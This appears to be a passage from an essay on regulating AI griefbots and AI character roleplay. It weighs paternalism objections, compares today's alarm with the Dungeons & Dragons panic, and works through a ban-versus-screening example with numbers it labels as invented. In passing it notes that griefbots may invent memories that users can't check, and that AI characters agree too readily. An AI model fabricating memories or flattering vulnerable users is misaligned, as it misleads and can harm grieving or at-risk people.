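Hatherley and colleagues describe a debate among philosophers about whether simulations of the dead, or griefbots, should be available only through clinics, like some medical devices. Podosky, whom they cite, argues that restricting griefbots is paternalistic, meaning it overrides people's choices for their own good.

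The charge is strong because adults may keep a dead husband's voicemail, talk to his photograph every night or pay a medium to contact him, all without a prescription. Any of these could prolong someone's grief. If Daniel understands that an AI is writing his mother's lines and still wants to read them, a law that stops him treats him as less able than other mourners to manage his grief. China's abandoned ban for the elderly would have treated people this way on the basis of age alone.

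The argument has limits. John Stuart Mill, who opposed most paternalism, thought it right to stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if he didn't know the danger and there was no time to warn him. Most people who build a griefbot don't know that it may invent memories they can't check. Telling them, and marking the invented parts, respects their choice and makes it better informed. Rules that require this restrict the company and leave the mourner free to do as he likes.

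The objection is also weak for children, whom parents and governments routinely protect from their own choices. Nor does it cover harm to other people. Daniel's sister, for example, may not want a company to hold their mother's messages, and she didn't agree to it.

So the argument counts heavily against banning adults from using griefbots, but much less against age limits or labelling rules. Its force against a prescription system is somewhere in between. Such a system would provide mourners with a therapist, and most of the case for safe use depends on having one, but at present therapists would be prescribing something that nobody has shown to work.

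### The Dungeons & Dragons panic

Ambrose warns lawmakers against a moral panic, and roleplaying games have caused one before. In 1982 an American teenager who played Dungeons & Dragons died by suicide. His mother, Patricia Pulling, blamed the game and founded a group called Bothered About Dungeons & Dragons. Over the following years, campaigners claimed the game led young people to suicide, murder and the occult, and that players lost track of what was real.

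Researchers who tested players did not find this. In a 1987 study, Armando Simón gave 68 players a personality questionnaire and found no link between how much they had played and emotional instability. Carter and Lester (1998) found that 20 male players were no more depressed or suicidal than other male students. Both studies were too small to detect a rare harm, but the campaigners' evidence was weaker still because it was mostly a list of players who had died. Therapists now use the game to treat social anxiety.

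Some of this applies directly to AI characters. Grieving parents deserve to be heard, but a list of deaths can't show how common such deaths are. Strange or violent fiction also isn't dangerous just because it alarms adults.

The comparison fails in other ways. Unlike a rulebook, an AI character answers a boy who says he wants to die, and lawyers can read its answer in the chat log. Dungeons & Dragons also needs several people in a room, who might notice that a friend has stopped eating, and the game ends when they go home. Its publisher earned nothing extra if someone played until four in the morning. Both alarms were about fiction, which may be the least dangerous part of AI character play. The new risks come from a partner that replies in private, agrees too readily and is available at any hour.

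### A comparison with invented numbers

A worked example can show what a choice between a ban and a screen depends on. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a service has 10,000 users, 200 of whom are at high risk of serious harm from character play. A screen that catches 80% of them blocks 160 and misses 40. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, it blocks 490 people who would have been fine and leaves 9,310 playing.

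A ban would stop everyone. Compared with the screen, it protects 40 more people and takes play away from 9,310 more. The break-even point is

low-risk users the screen lets through ÷ high-risk users the screen misses = 9,310 ÷ 40 ≈ 233

The ban does more good than the screen only if protecting one high-risk person outweighs the benefits that about 233 people lose. Many people would say it does if the harm is a death and the benefit is a few pleasant evenings, but they might not if the harm is a bad month and the benefit is the courage to phone an estranged father.

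The answer also depends on what "high risk" means. If only one in ten people in that group would come to harm, the ban prevents four harms rather than 40, and each must outweigh about 2,328 lost benefits to justify it.

Changing the other assumptions can move the result a long way in either direction.

| Assumption | Extra people protected by a ban | Extra people who lose play | Lost benefits that each protected person must outweigh |
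|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 9,310 | 233 |
| The screen catches only 40% of high-risk users | 120 | 9,310 | 78 |
| Users are 13; 10% are at high risk and the screen catches half | 500 | 8,550 | 17 |
| Half of the missed high-risk users move to another service, and a tenth of the others do | 20 | 8,379 | 419 |
| A tenth of the missed high-risk users move, and 30% of the others do | 36 | 6,517 | 181 |

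Age changes the answer most. If more 13-year-olds are at high risk and they are harder to screen, the threshold for justifying a ban for them is 17 instead of 233. This is the best argument for treating children differently from adults, and it holds even if children's fun matters just as much. But it depends on the real risk being higher for children, which is plausible but unmeasured.

The case for a ban is also stronger when screening for vulnerable users is less reliable. How often screening fails is the point of disagreement between people who say that nobody can reliably spot these users and people who say that a good screen makes a ban unnecessary. A company could help by publishing its screen's failure rate.

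The two rows about moving to other services are based on the assumption that the new service is as risky as the old one. If it has no safeguards, the result can be much worse. Suppose half of the 40 missed users move to an app where they are twice as likely to come to harm. The ban then leaves 20 people facing double the original risk instead of 40 facing the original risk, so the expected number of harms is unchanged, even though more than 8,000 others have lost their play. If the new app were three times as risky, the ban would cause more harm than it prevented.

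The comparison also includes only one alternative to a ban, the screen. A service that let the 40 missed users play but ended scenes, limited hours and stepped out of character in a crisis might halve their risk. If it did, a ban would prevent only half as much additional harm, and the bar would rise from 233 to about 466. Lawmakers who want to justify a ban for adults would therefore have to compare it with the best set of conditions they could enforce. Companies that oppose a ban would have to show that they enforce those conditions even late at night and a hundred messages into a story.
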